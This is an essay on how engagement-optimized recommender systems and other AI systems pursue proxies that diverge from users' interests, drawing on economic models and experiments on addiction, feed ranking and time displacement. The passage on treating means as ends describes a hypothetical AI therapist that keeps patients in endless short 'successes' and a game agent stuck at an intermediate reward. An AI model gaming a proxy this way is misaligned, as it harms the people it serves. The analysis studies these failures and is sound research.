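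Wang and Huang reach a similar conclusion about aspects of quality that go together. If careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, a developer who rewards accuracy will also get some coherence. They add that this reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it, as long as some unmeasured aspect is imperfectly related to the measured ones. How well retention tracks sleep is therefore an empirical question, and there are reasons to doubt that it does so closely. The effects of lost sleep build up slowly, and a tired subscriber may blame her job. She may also forget to cancel, or stay because her conversations are stored in the product. Any of these could raise a system's retention as much as making her life better would.

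### When a step towards the goal counts as the goal

A measure can also fail when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies proxies that reward progress towards a goal as if the progress were valuable in itself. Developers can easily create such a proxy when they infer rewards from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy, and the choice alone does not show which.

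Their example has three states. The common state gives no reward, and an agent that tries to leave it has only a small probability of succeeding in each period. If it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per period. It can stay there or move on to a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is one in a hundred. An agent that always heads for the goal then averages about 0.97 per period. Now suppose the proxy assigns 5 to the intermediate state and keeps the goal at 100. Measured by the proxy, heading for the goal averages about 1.03 per period, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays in the intermediate state permanently and loses 1 in every period, the worst possible result in this example.

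The mistake is so harmful because the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can easily revisit an intermediate state that does no good in itself. Some uses of people's time have both features. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who learn in treatment to resist a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If the proxy rewards each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, a therapist scores highest by producing short successes for ever, while the patient spends hours in sessions that look like progress.

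This extends the model of omitted values to products that people use in order to stop needing them. Return visits to such a product are a means to that goal, so a company that treats them as the goal itself has a measure that rises when the product fails. The evidence is thin so far. The theorem covers only the three-state example, the therapist is hypothetical, and the real cases come mostly from arcade games. In one, an agent with a reward function learned from people's judgements climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching the key it needed to complete the level. Marklund and colleagues also expect that a well-intentioned provider would notice and fix such a therapist, though the next version might get stuck at another step.

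### Changing the measure along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies, and the simpler one is to forbid the system to affect anything outside the proxy. If all omitted attributes stay constant, raising a suitably chosen proxy also raises utility. This is hard to enforce for a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. And if the woman has filled all sixteen hours, a feed that must leave her sleep, company and thought unchanged cannot take any more of her time, so the rule also blocks the useful step from fifteen minutes to an hour.

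Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main proposal is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, a person checks the state of the world and then keeps the current proxy, replaces it or switches the system off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a system might destroy a large amount of an omitted value for a tiny gain in the score, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted attributes only what it needs to raise the measured ones. The person should then put into the proxy the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that for small enough steps this always increases utility.

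In the time budget, the sensitivity of an activity is its weight divided by its hours. With a quarter of an hour in the feed, the feed has a sensitivity of 4 and the other activities about 0.95, so the system should optimize for feed time. At one hour, all four have a sensitivity of 1, and the system should stop. By four hours, the feed is down to 0.25 and the others are at 1.25, so the proxy should now reward sleep, company or thought. In theory, combining the two remedies does even better, because the process converges to the best possible state if the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes and the system holds the rest constant.

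The guarantee holds only if the system does not change the world much between reviews and does not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy. A company that reviews its ranking measure once a year may find that time spent on the feed has risen from fifteen minutes to four hours since the last review. Marklund and colleagues (2026) also recommend updating objectives continually, but they leave open under what conditions this would prevent the worst outcomes.

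The remedy also assumes that the person knows more than she can tell the system. In the model, she can describe only a few attributes at a time, but she always knows how much every attribute matters to her. In practice, designers who leave out a value because they cannot measure it also cannot tell when it has come to matter more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use "human" for whoever designs the system, and in their recommender example the designer's utility includes advertising revenue. They model the designer and the user as one person with one set of values. If they are different people, regular updates will serve the designer's values. A company that sells advertising may still want more feed time when the user is already at four hours.

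## Engagement and what people endorse

The score that a social media feed maximizes is usually a weighted sum of predictions about what a person will do next. When the woman opens the video app, its models estimate, for each available clip, how likely she is to watch it to the end, like it, reply to it or come back to the app later. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that engineers have chosen, adds up the results and sorts the clips by their totals:

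score = w₁P(watch) + w₂P(like) + w₃P(reply) + w₄P(return)

Real systems use more terms. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The order of posts matters because people respond most to those near the top. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which studied a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, found that a post's position strongly affected how often users liked or reposted it.

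Suppose an app can show a woman either a clip of strangers quarrelling over a parking space or one of her brother showing off his allotment.

| | Weight | Quarrel | Allotment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch to the end | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Return that evening | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Score | | 2.05 | 1.60 |

The quarrel comes first, mainly because an 8% chance that she will reply adds 0.80 to its score. If a friend asked her the next morning which clip she would rather have seen, she would name her brother's. The predictions may be perfectly accurate, because the weights produce this order, and it would reverse if the engineers set the weight on replies below 2.5. They could also predict how she would answer a survey asking whether she wants more clips like this one. If the chance of a yes is 0.2 for the quarrel and 0.7 for her brother's clip,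 giving that answer a weight of one narrowly puts his clip first, by 2.30 to 2.25. But platforms rarely observe such answers, which Milli and colleagues give as the reason engagement is still the main target.

Ranking determines which clip comes next, while other features affect how often she has to decide whether to keep watching. Autoplay starts the next clip unless she stops it. Endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page, where she would otherwise have to ask for more. A notification can prompt her to visit while she is doing something else. Sending fewer notifications can still increase use over time. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from experiments at technology companies, reports that when Facebook started sending people only the notifications relevant to them, they at first spent less time on the site, but after a year they spent more than the control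 group.

### Use, habit and addiction

Engagement is only a record of behaviour. A preference is what a person would choose from the options in front of her, and it can differ between nine in the evening, with her phone in her hand, and the next morning. Endorsed use is use she approves of on reflection. When use is habitual, use today increases use tomorrow. She may well endorse a habit, as when she checks the weather every morning and is glad she did.

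Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, meaning that people consume more than they would have chosen in advance. This is an economic definition, not a diagnosis. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same research, notes that the American manual of mental disorders recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but does not list social media addiction. The brief also calls a feature of an app addictive if people choosing in advance would rather be without it, and engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time on the app. Both kinds of feature increase time spent, which is one difficulty for lawsuits like the one Meta and Google lost in March 2026.

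### Why more use can mean more value or less

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a company that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They imagine a well-meaning party host in a similar position, who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

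The model treats a user as two decision-makers. The reflective one, which Kleinberg and colleagues call system 2, gets an average value *v* from each clip until she has had enough, and after each clip there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. Every clip also has an opportunity cost, *W*. The impulsive one, system 1, responds only to the clip in front of her. With probability *p* a clip appeals to this impulse, and she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness. The expected number of clips T and their expected net value S are

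T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with *q* covers the clips she wants, and the part with *p* covers those she watches after she has had enough, which bring her nothing and still cost *W* each. If S would be negative, she does not open the app at all. With *W* set to 1, some possible evenings look like this:

| | v | q | p | Clips | Net value |
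|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Longer interest | 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| Longer but thinner | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 4 |

The company sees 20 clips in each of the last three cases. If its content holds her interest for longer, her evening is worth twice as much to her as before. If the content only strengthens her urge to keep watching, the evening is worth nothing to her. The "longer but thinner" case is like a long series of repair videos that she watches to the end because she needs the answer, not on impulse, when a short series would have done.

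If the company made the moreish clips even more so, she would stop opening the app. Its engineers would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero, much as some heavy users suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero. Raising moreishness can sometimes benefit her, though, because clips that appeal to impulse may also be more enjoyable. Suppose *v* is 2 plus 0.4 times *p*. Her net value then peaks at a moreishness of 0.5, where she watches 11 clips for a net value of 11. A company maximizing engagement would continue to about 0.93, where she watches 24 clips for a net value of zero.

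In this model, autoplay raises *p* because it makes her less likely to stop and consider whether to go on. A suggested break lowers *p*. Companies can use both as tests. If many people leave when the app suggests a break, they had probably already had enough. If autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

Two of the model's assumptions favour a tidy answer. It assumes the user knows exactly how much a visit will be worth on average, so she never keeps using an app that makes her worse off. It also treats the reflective decision-maker's preferences as the person's real ones, which defenders of revealed preference dispute.

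### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

Allcott and colleagues tried to measure how much more time people spend on apps than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

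To test for habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, or 39% less. The gap was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. Participants predicted this after-effect well. But when they learned three weeks ahead that payments were coming, they hardly cut back, although a weaker habit would have made the money easier to earn. It seems that people can know a habit is forming and still ignore it when deciding how much to use their phones.

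To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave a random group a tool for setting a daily limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not immediately override it. They were not paid to use the tool, but 78% set limits tight enough to bind and kept using them into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks.

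The best-known figure from the study is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, about 48 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues assumed that the limits removed self-control problems completely, which gives a direct effect of 22 minutes. But using an app less today also weakens the habit, which lowers use tomorrow, and in their economic model this eventually increases the effect to 48 minutes. More than half of the 48 minutes is therefore a projection that depends on assumptions such as linear demand. Alternative assumptions mostly gave larger effects, partly because the limits may not have removed the whole problem, but the 22-minute estimate depends least on the model.

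People vary widely around these averages. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They caution that the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so dominant, and that the participants were adult volunteers. They also note that the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, and that the tool would probably have had less effect without that guidance.

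Using the apps less improved people's overall well-being only modestly. It rose by 0.09 standard deviations in the paid group, mostly because they could concentrate better. The effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance. People can therefore spend an hour in a way they don't endorse without being much worse off.

Limits that other people choose work much less well. The Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking Beyond the Limits of Screen Time* describes four studies in which Bradley and colleagues asked young adults to limit their social media use to 30 or 60 minutes a day and sent them daily reminders. In the fourth study, only 1.7% kept to the limit every day, more than half never did, and well-being did not significantly improve. Participants may have found it hard to stop, or may not have wanted to cut down to 30 minutes.

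### Comparing a ranked feed with what users say they want

Milli and colleagues studied individual posts instead of total time. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then went through the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

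They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked timeline contained much more anger than the chronological one and more hostility towards the other political side, and its tweets left readers feeling worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline, so the ranking increased use while choosing posts that people wanted only a little more, and political posts that they wanted less.

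The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the twenty or so collected. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the fall in hostility came from dropping tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People may sincerely want a feed that confirms their views, so a feed they endorse is not necessarily better for public life. The result might change with a larger pool, since the engagement ranking had already chosen about half of these tweets.

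### Experiments that changed the ranking

Several recent experiments have tested what happens when a feed ranks for something other than engagement. The largest academic one, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to alter the feeds of 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. It randomly assigned people to the normal feed or to one of five alternatives, including ones that promoted constructive posts, added credible news or replaced political posts with ones likely to interest supporters of both parties. On average, the alternatives reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Hostility between the two groups of supporters fell slightly. So a company could apparently rank differently without losing much use,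 at least on desktop computers.

But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not change. The researchers had picked the values behind these rankings, and users may not have shared them. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool built by Kolluri and colleagues that instead lets people re-rank their own feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

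*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarizes a seven-week experiment in which researchers randomly assigned active X users to a ranked or chronological feed. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement, but the reverse switch had no comparable effect. One possible reason is that people follow accounts the ranking has shown them, and keep seeing those accounts after they switch to the chronological feed.

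Companies have also changed what their own rankings optimize for, usually to another kind of user behaviour. In 2025 Pinterest, a service for collecting images, trained one of its rankings to predict whether users would come back to an item. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that the change increased such revisits by around 1% in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group. Coming back to a recipe a week later is probably better evidence of a considered choice than clicking on it once. The benefits of favouring quality can also take time to appear. *Evaluating for the long term* cites an industry paper which found that signals of quality were associated with lower predicted engagement but could increase long-term retention. The effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size, so a company that tests for two weeks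 may reject a change that would have kept more users.

Rankings that keep learning can also make a well-meant change backfire. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a short-video platform in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Between one and five in the morning, the platform boosted these clips for a random group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, and total use by 2.18%. Luo and colleagues explain that the ranking had previously shown some of these users too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the feed kept recommending similar videos for weeks after it ended. They describe this as better matching, and it may have been. But usage figures cannot show whether the videos were, in the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, more valuable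 or only more moreish.

### The case for trusting what people do

The standard economic objection is that people's choices show what they prefer. It also gives reason to doubt surveys, because people don't have to act on their answers. Many people say they would like to read more serious journalism, then watch people argue instead. On this view, their answers describe who they would like to be, and a company that ranked content by those answers would give them a feed they admired but didn't use. Approval is also a proxy, as developers have found with chatbots trained on users' ratings.

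Defenders of this view can also cite estimates of what platforms are worth to their users. Economists ask how much people would have to be paid to give up a platform for a month, then multiply the average by the number of users and by twelve. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that single platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to American users, beyond what they pay. They estimate that social media users in the country together lose about $20.3 billion a year from self-control problems, and conclude that overuse does not imply that social media harms consumers overall.

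The large benefit and the smaller loss are compatible, because an all-or-nothing payment measures the value of the whole service and is a poor guide to the value of the last part of the evening. Suppose the moreishness in the earlier table were 5/6. The woman would watch 15 clips, five more than she wanted, and her visit would still be worth 5. She would demand money to give up the app but would also pay to avoid the last five clips.

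People who stress self-control problems have further reasons to discount the large valuations. Someone may demand a high price to leave a platform out of habit, or because her friends would all stay on it. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), which makes such estimates, warns that multiplying a monthly figure by twelve may overstate the yearly value. In an experiment published in 2020, researchers paid people to leave Facebook for a month, and those people afterwards valued further months of it less.

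Defenders of revealed preference can also explain the limit tool. Setting a limit is itself a choice, and $4.20 for three weeks is not much. More fundamentally, they can ask why a limit someone sets in the morning should override their wish to be entertained when they are tired at nine. Plans can be wrong too, especially about how tired one will be. This is a fair objection to treating every broken plan as a failure of self-control, but it is harder to apply to people who lived with their limits for weeks, could have relaxed them from one day to the next, and mostly kept them. The answers in the Twitter study do not look purely aspirational either, since people trying to appear better than they are would be unlikely to ask to keep the attacks on their opponents.

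The word "addiction" can also be criticized for treating ordinary enjoyment as an illness, and this is partly fair for the survey scales. In the 2020 experiment, 84% of participants said they often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as a sign of moderate addiction. One was checking the phone on waking, which over 70% did, and another was using it to relax before sleep. By that standard, many people would count as addicted to novels too. But the 31% estimate doesn't depend on these scales, because it comes from how people responded to payments and limits.

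Both accounts probably describe some of the people in the experiment. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and the simplest explanation is that they were using them as much as they liked. Another 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. If they then chose binding limits and kept them, longer viewing times are poor evidence that they found the extra time worthwhile.

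## What media time displaces

An hour on a feed usually comes out of some other use of the day, and premise (3) requires that part of it comes out of something the person values more. Displacement is the reduction in one activity caused by time spent on another. To measure it, researchers have to compare a person's actual day with the day she would otherwise have had. For each activity *i*, the displacement is

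Dᵢ = tᵢ* − tᵢ

where tᵢ is the time the activity took and tᵢ* is the time it would have taken without the feed.

Suppose the woman with the phone watches clips for an hour. Without the app, she would have watched television for forty minutes, talked to her brother for ten and gone to bed ten minutes earlier. Most of the displacement is then substitution between screens, and she loses little from it unless she liked the programme better than the clips. On another evening she might watch while the pasta boils, which takes no clock time from the cooking. And if a clip of her brother's allotment makes her ring him up, the app adds to her conversation, an effect researchers call complementarity. In *Who weaved my behavior cocoon?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found signs of it in British time-use data from 2016 to 2020. Using digital media for leisure tended to enhance people's other activities,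 while using them for work tended to displace those activities.

What media time displaces also depends on the alternative researchers compare it with. To isolate the effect of optimization, they would need to compare an app with a version of the same app whose feed is less well tuned to hold users' attention. Nearly all the research instead compares life with a medium to life without it.

*Where Does the Time Go?* (Hall, Johnson and Ross, 2019) describes two rules of thumb that media researchers drew from the spread of television. The first, functional similarity, is that a new medium mostly replaces older ones that served the same purpose. In the 1950s, for example, television drew people away from the cinema and children away from comic books and the radio. The second is that a new medium takes a little time from many loosely organized activities before it takes any from school or paid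 work, which people control less. If both rules still hold, time spent watching clips will come mainly from television and loosely organized activities.

### How a time diary works

Much of the evidence comes from time diaries, which are records of everything a person did over one day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) collects them by telephone. An interviewer takes each respondent through the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and records how long each activity lasted and, except for sleep and other personal care, where the respondent was and who was with them. Each respondent completes only one diary, and about 6,100 people took part in 2025. Statisticians then average the minutes for each activity over all respondents, including those who didn't do it that day.

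The main advantage of a time diary is that its entries have to add up to 24 hours. Surveys that ask about usual habits lack this check, so someone can report that she usually sleeps eight hours, works ten and spends seven with her family, for a total of 25.

The method captures phone use poorly. When people report two activities at once, the interviewer asks which was the main one and records only that, with an exception for looking after young children. If they can't choose, the interviewer records the one they mentioned first. Suppose the woman answers messages while she cooks, watches a video on her phone during dinner, and scrolls through half of an hour-long television programme. Her phone may have been in use for an hour and a half, but the diary would show only cooking, eating and television. She would also be unlikely to remember thirty glances of a few seconds each.

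The categories also obscure how people spend some of their time. A film watched on a phone counts as television. Dinner with a friend counts as eating and drinking, so the figure for socializing leaves out much of the time people spend in company.

### The American figures for 2015 and 2025

Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 35 minutes a day socializing and communicating in 2025, compared with 41 minutes in 2015. The share who did so on a given day fell from 38% to 30%. Over the same decade, time spent on games and leisure computer use rose from 25 to 37 minutes a day, and 15- to 19-year-olds averaged an hour and a half. That category includes board games as well as social media and video games. Television still took up 2.6 hours a day, half of all leisure time.

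Average time spent socializing fell between 2015 and 2025 because more people had days with no socializing. Those who did socialize on a given day spent slightly longer on it, about 117 minutes in 2025 compared with about 108 in 2015. These figures come from dividing the average minutes by the share of people who took part.

National averages can't show whether screens displaced company, even though the rise of twelve minutes is more than enough to account for the fall of six. The two averages could have moved for separate reasons. In those ten years Americans lived through a pandemic, many began to work from home, and the population grew older. The people who see less of their friends may not be the ones who play more games. Or people may have turned to games because their friends had moved away or were busy.

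The 2025 survey also has no diaries for 30 September to 11 November because of that autumn's federal government shutdown. To fill the gap, the statisticians gave extra weight to diaries from 12 November to 30 December. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that time use has historically varied little by season, but that nobody can quantify the effect. The weeks with extra weight include Thanksgiving and Christmas, when people visit their families, so the true fall in socializing could be slightly larger than six minutes.

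### Comparing people who spend more and less time online

An early attempt to estimate displacement from these diaries was made by Wallsten (2015), in *What Are We Not Doing When We Are Online?* He used about 124,000 diaries from 2003 to 2011 and compared people who reported more leisure time online with otherwise similar people who reported less. His estimates allow for age, sex, income, education, family, employment status and the day of the week, among other things. Multiplying them by sixty gives the time that goes missing for each hour online:

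| Activity | Minutes less per hour of online leisure |
|---|---|
| All other leisure | 17.6 |
| – of which television and films | 7.2 |
| – of which socializing offline | 3.2 |
| – of which relaxing and thinking | 2.2 |
| Work | 16.1 |
| Personal care, including sleep | 7.3 |
| Travel | 5.8 |
| Household activities | 4.0 |
| Education | 3.4 |

Smaller categories make up the rest. The losses must total roughly an hour because every diary covers exactly 24 hours, so the method couldn't have found that online leisure displaces nothing. It can suggest which activities lose the time. About two-fifths of the hour seems to come from work and personal care (which includes sleep), which the rules of thumb from the television age would not have predicted.

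These figures describe an internet that has largely disappeared. Wallsten's measure excluded email, games and online video, leaving mostly social networks, search and similar sites. The average person spent about thirteen minutes a day on these, which at his rates would mean about forty seconds less socializing a day.

A more serious problem is that people who spend a lot of time online on a given day may differ from others in ways the data don't show. Someone with a day off, for example, has more time for the internet and does no work, so her diary adds to the apparent loss of work even though the internet didn't cause it. Wallsten made the same point about sleep, since people with insomnia may go online because they can't sleep, and he called his results correlations. Forman (2015), in *Comment on "What Are We Not Doing When We Are Online?"*, agreed that the pattern could reflect displacement,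 the reverse, or some third factor, because the data only compare different people. He added that the survey's measure caught only a fraction of online time, which another estimate put at nearly 14 hours a week at home. If the missing hours displaced different activities, the table is incomplete even as a set of correlations. He suggested, among other things, following groups of similar people over time to see whether their other activities shrank as their online time grew.

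### Before and after a first phone

Studies that follow individuals over time are better still. Röhlke (2025), *Does mobile phone use in early adolescence displace enrichment, physical activity, and sleep?*, compares Australian children before and after they got their first mobile phone. The details here come from the working-paper version, Röhlke (2024), *Changes in early adolescents' time use after acquiring their first mobile phone*. The children kept diaries for one day in 2014, when they were 10 or 11, and for another in 2016. Between those two days, 1,319 got their own phone and 538 did not.

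The design is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among children who got a phone) − (change among children who did not)

If television time had fallen by ten minutes in the first group and risen by ten in the second, the estimate would be a loss of twenty minutes. Fixed differences between the children, such as one family's fondness for television, cancel out. But the method assumes both groups would have changed in the same way if nobody had got a phone. Girls and city children were more likely to get one, and their habits may change differently as they grow up, so Röhlke also matched the groups on sex, place of residence, family background and school performance.

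Getting a phone reduced the time children spent watching television, films or videos by 27.6 minutes a day, from a starting average of 143. Röhlke found no statistically significant change in sleep, organized sport, homework, reading for pleasure, or cultural and other enriching activities. Functional similarity predicts this pattern. Parents who limit total screen time may have reinforced the shift away from other screens by making their children trade one for another.

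The lack of an effect is weaker evidence than it looks. Cultural and other enriching activities fell by an estimated 10.1 minutes a day, just short of statistical significance once the groups were matched. Sleep varied more from child to child than those activities did, so the study would probably also have missed a loss of ten minutes' sleep a night. Röhlke could identify only 15 minutes of phone use a day in the diaries at age 12 or 13, although he cites estimates of around four hours for adolescents in general. The data did not distinguish smartphones from simple phones, and two years may be too short to show an effect, since parents relax their rules as children get older. Studies with other designs have been less reassuring. HealthDay's *Smartphone ownership linked to depression in early adolescence* reports higher odds of insufficient sleep among those who had acquired a smartphone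 in the past year. Alexander, Nguyen-Louie and colleagues (2025), in *Adolescent smartphone use, sleep, and physical activity*, used sensors and found that greater use predicted fewer steps. Both results are associations, so some of the doubts about Wallsten's apply to them too.

### What people do when researchers take the medium away

An experiment can directly test how people spend their day when they give up social media. In 2017, Hall and colleagues recruited daily social media users and randomly assigned them to use it as usual or to stay off Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Snapchat for one, two, three or four weeks. Every evening for 28 days, participants divided their 16 waking hours among 19 activities. Unlike the American survey, the form had a separate category for social media, and participants reported 72 minutes of it on days when they were allowed to use it. The final analysis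 covered 135 people and 3,026 days.

| Activity | Minutes on days with social media | Minutes on days without |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 99 | 133 |
| Looking after children or other family | 33 | 52 |
| Cooking and cleaning | 36 | 47 |
| Browsing the internet | 24 | 33 |
| Sleeping during the 16 hours | 38 | 47 |
| Driving | 60 | 66 |
| Socializing at work or school | 29 | 22 |
| Socializing with close friends and family | 113 | 108 |

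All of these differences except the one for close friends and family were statistically significant. The six increases add up to 88 minutes, more than the 72 freed by abstaining, so some of them must partly reflect falls in other activities or differences between the people being compared. When the researchers compared the same 69 people on and off social media, only two differences remained. Off social media, participants worked for 132 minutes instead of 100 and browsed for 33 instead of 27.

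The rise in work may be due more to better concentration during the working day than to a change in its length. Many people check social media at their desks, and a participant who did so for ten minutes could record ten minutes of social media and ten minutes less work. Once she stopped, the same ten minutes would count as work.

Hall and colleagues argued that social media mainly displaces unpleasant or neutral activities, because people reported a worse mood on days when they worked more or slept more during their usual waking hours. For premise (3), this confuses how pleasant an activity is with how much people value it. People look after a baby or finish a report partly for what comes of it, and they can find an hour of either tiring and still value it more than an hour of scrolling. The researchers acknowledged that their measure of daily mood left out any sense of accomplishment.

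Their sample also has gaps. They excluded 31 people who were supposed to stay off social media but did not, and those may have been the people whose use displaced the most other activity. Half of the participants were 20 or younger. The researchers noted that what people do during a few weeks off social media may not be what they gave up when they joined years earlier.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a randomly chosen group deactivated their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They spent less time online overall, so they did not move all their scrolling to other sites. They spent more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. They knew less about the news but reported somewhat greater well-being, which suggests that what they did instead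 was, on the whole, no worse for them than Facebook.

A later trial removed much more. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025), participants installed an app that blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks but still allowed calls and texts. The four-week randomized trial included 467 people with an average age of 32, according to the McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. Castelo and colleagues report that average screen time in the group that started with the block fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then rose to 265 afterwards. During the block, as AARP summarizes the findings, participants spent more time seeing people in person, exercising and being in nature.

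A block that frees about two and a half hours a day leaves room for activities that don't fit into a spare ten minutes, such as a walk or an evening with friends. That may be one reason why participants spent more time with other people in this trial but not in the smaller abstinence study. Expectations may also have contributed. Participants knew the trial was about smartphones, as Ferdinand notes in an article on it, and some may have planned the two weeks as a retreat. Those who kept the block on for at least ten days had also started with better mental health and attention than the rest, so their experience may not be typical.

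### Video games and working hours

Hall's participants were mostly young and often students, so their working minutes are weak evidence of whether entertainment keeps people out of jobs. The economists Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Charles and Erik Hurst studied that question in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*. American men in their twenties had cut their working hours more than older men had, and according to time diaries, they spent much of the extra leisure on video games and other recreational computing.

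Young men may have worked less and gamed more because they had trouble finding work, or because better games made work somewhat less appealing. To separate the two explanations, Aguiar and colleagues estimated how much gaming normally increases when young men have more free time. They found that gaming increases proportionally more than free time does, which makes it what they call a leisure luxury. But actual gaming had grown even more than this relationship predicted. They attributed the excess to improvements in the games, and calculated that these improvements could account for part of the fall in young men's working hours relative to older men's.

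The calculation depends on treating the unexplained growth in gaming as a measure of quality. Gaming might also have grown because friends were online too, or because other ways of spending an evening had become more expensive. A fall in working hours also would not by itself support premise (3). A man who works less because he enjoys his games may have made the choice he wanted, though he may have given too little weight to the experience and later earnings he gives up. Still, the study is a useful correction to the idea that entertainment competes only with other entertainment.

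### Which losses have good evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest that media time displaces time on other screens. Australian children watched less television when they got phones, and adults watched more when they left Facebook. Hall's participants turned to web browsing. These studies covered different ages and used different designs, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain all the results. The results also weaken the argument about AI systems, because a person who swaps an hour of television for an hour of clips may have lost very little.

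There is also reasonably good evidence that media use reduces time with other people, at least among adults. In two randomized experiments, people socialized more when they gave up Facebook or mobile internet, which is much stronger evidence than the national decline in socializing since 2015. The size of the effect is uncertain. Hall and colleagues found no increase in socializing with close friends and family, which suggests that the effect depends on whose habits change and by how much. The evidence is weaker for work and household tasks. The within-person comparison in the abstinence study supports a loss of working time, but it does not support the increases in housework and child care.

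None of these studies isolates the effect of optimization. People who leave Facebook lose messages from friends and event invitations as well as the ranked feed. The ranking experiments described earlier come closer, and in those, alternative rankings hardly changed average use. Autoplay, notifications and years of gradual tuning could matter much more than one change of ranking. Still, not everything people regain by leaving a platform should be attributed to optimization.

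These methods are least informative about night-time sleep. Hall's diary left out the eight hours in which people normally sleep, Wallsten's correlation could reflect insomnia, and Röhlke's estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest loss of sleep. Diary respondents may also forget a quarter of an hour spent on the phone after turning off the light.

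## Sleep

In an earnings interview on 17 April 2017, Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, played down the threat from rival streaming services. He said that viewers who get addicted to a show stay up late to watch it, and that "we're competing with sleep, on the margin" (Netflix, 2017). By "on the margin" he presumably meant that the next episode may take up the last half hour before viewers would have slept, rather than the whole night. He was describing his market, not reporting a measurement. But he counted sleep as a competitor even though Netflix then earned its money from subscriptions and a late-night hour of viewing brought in nothing directly.

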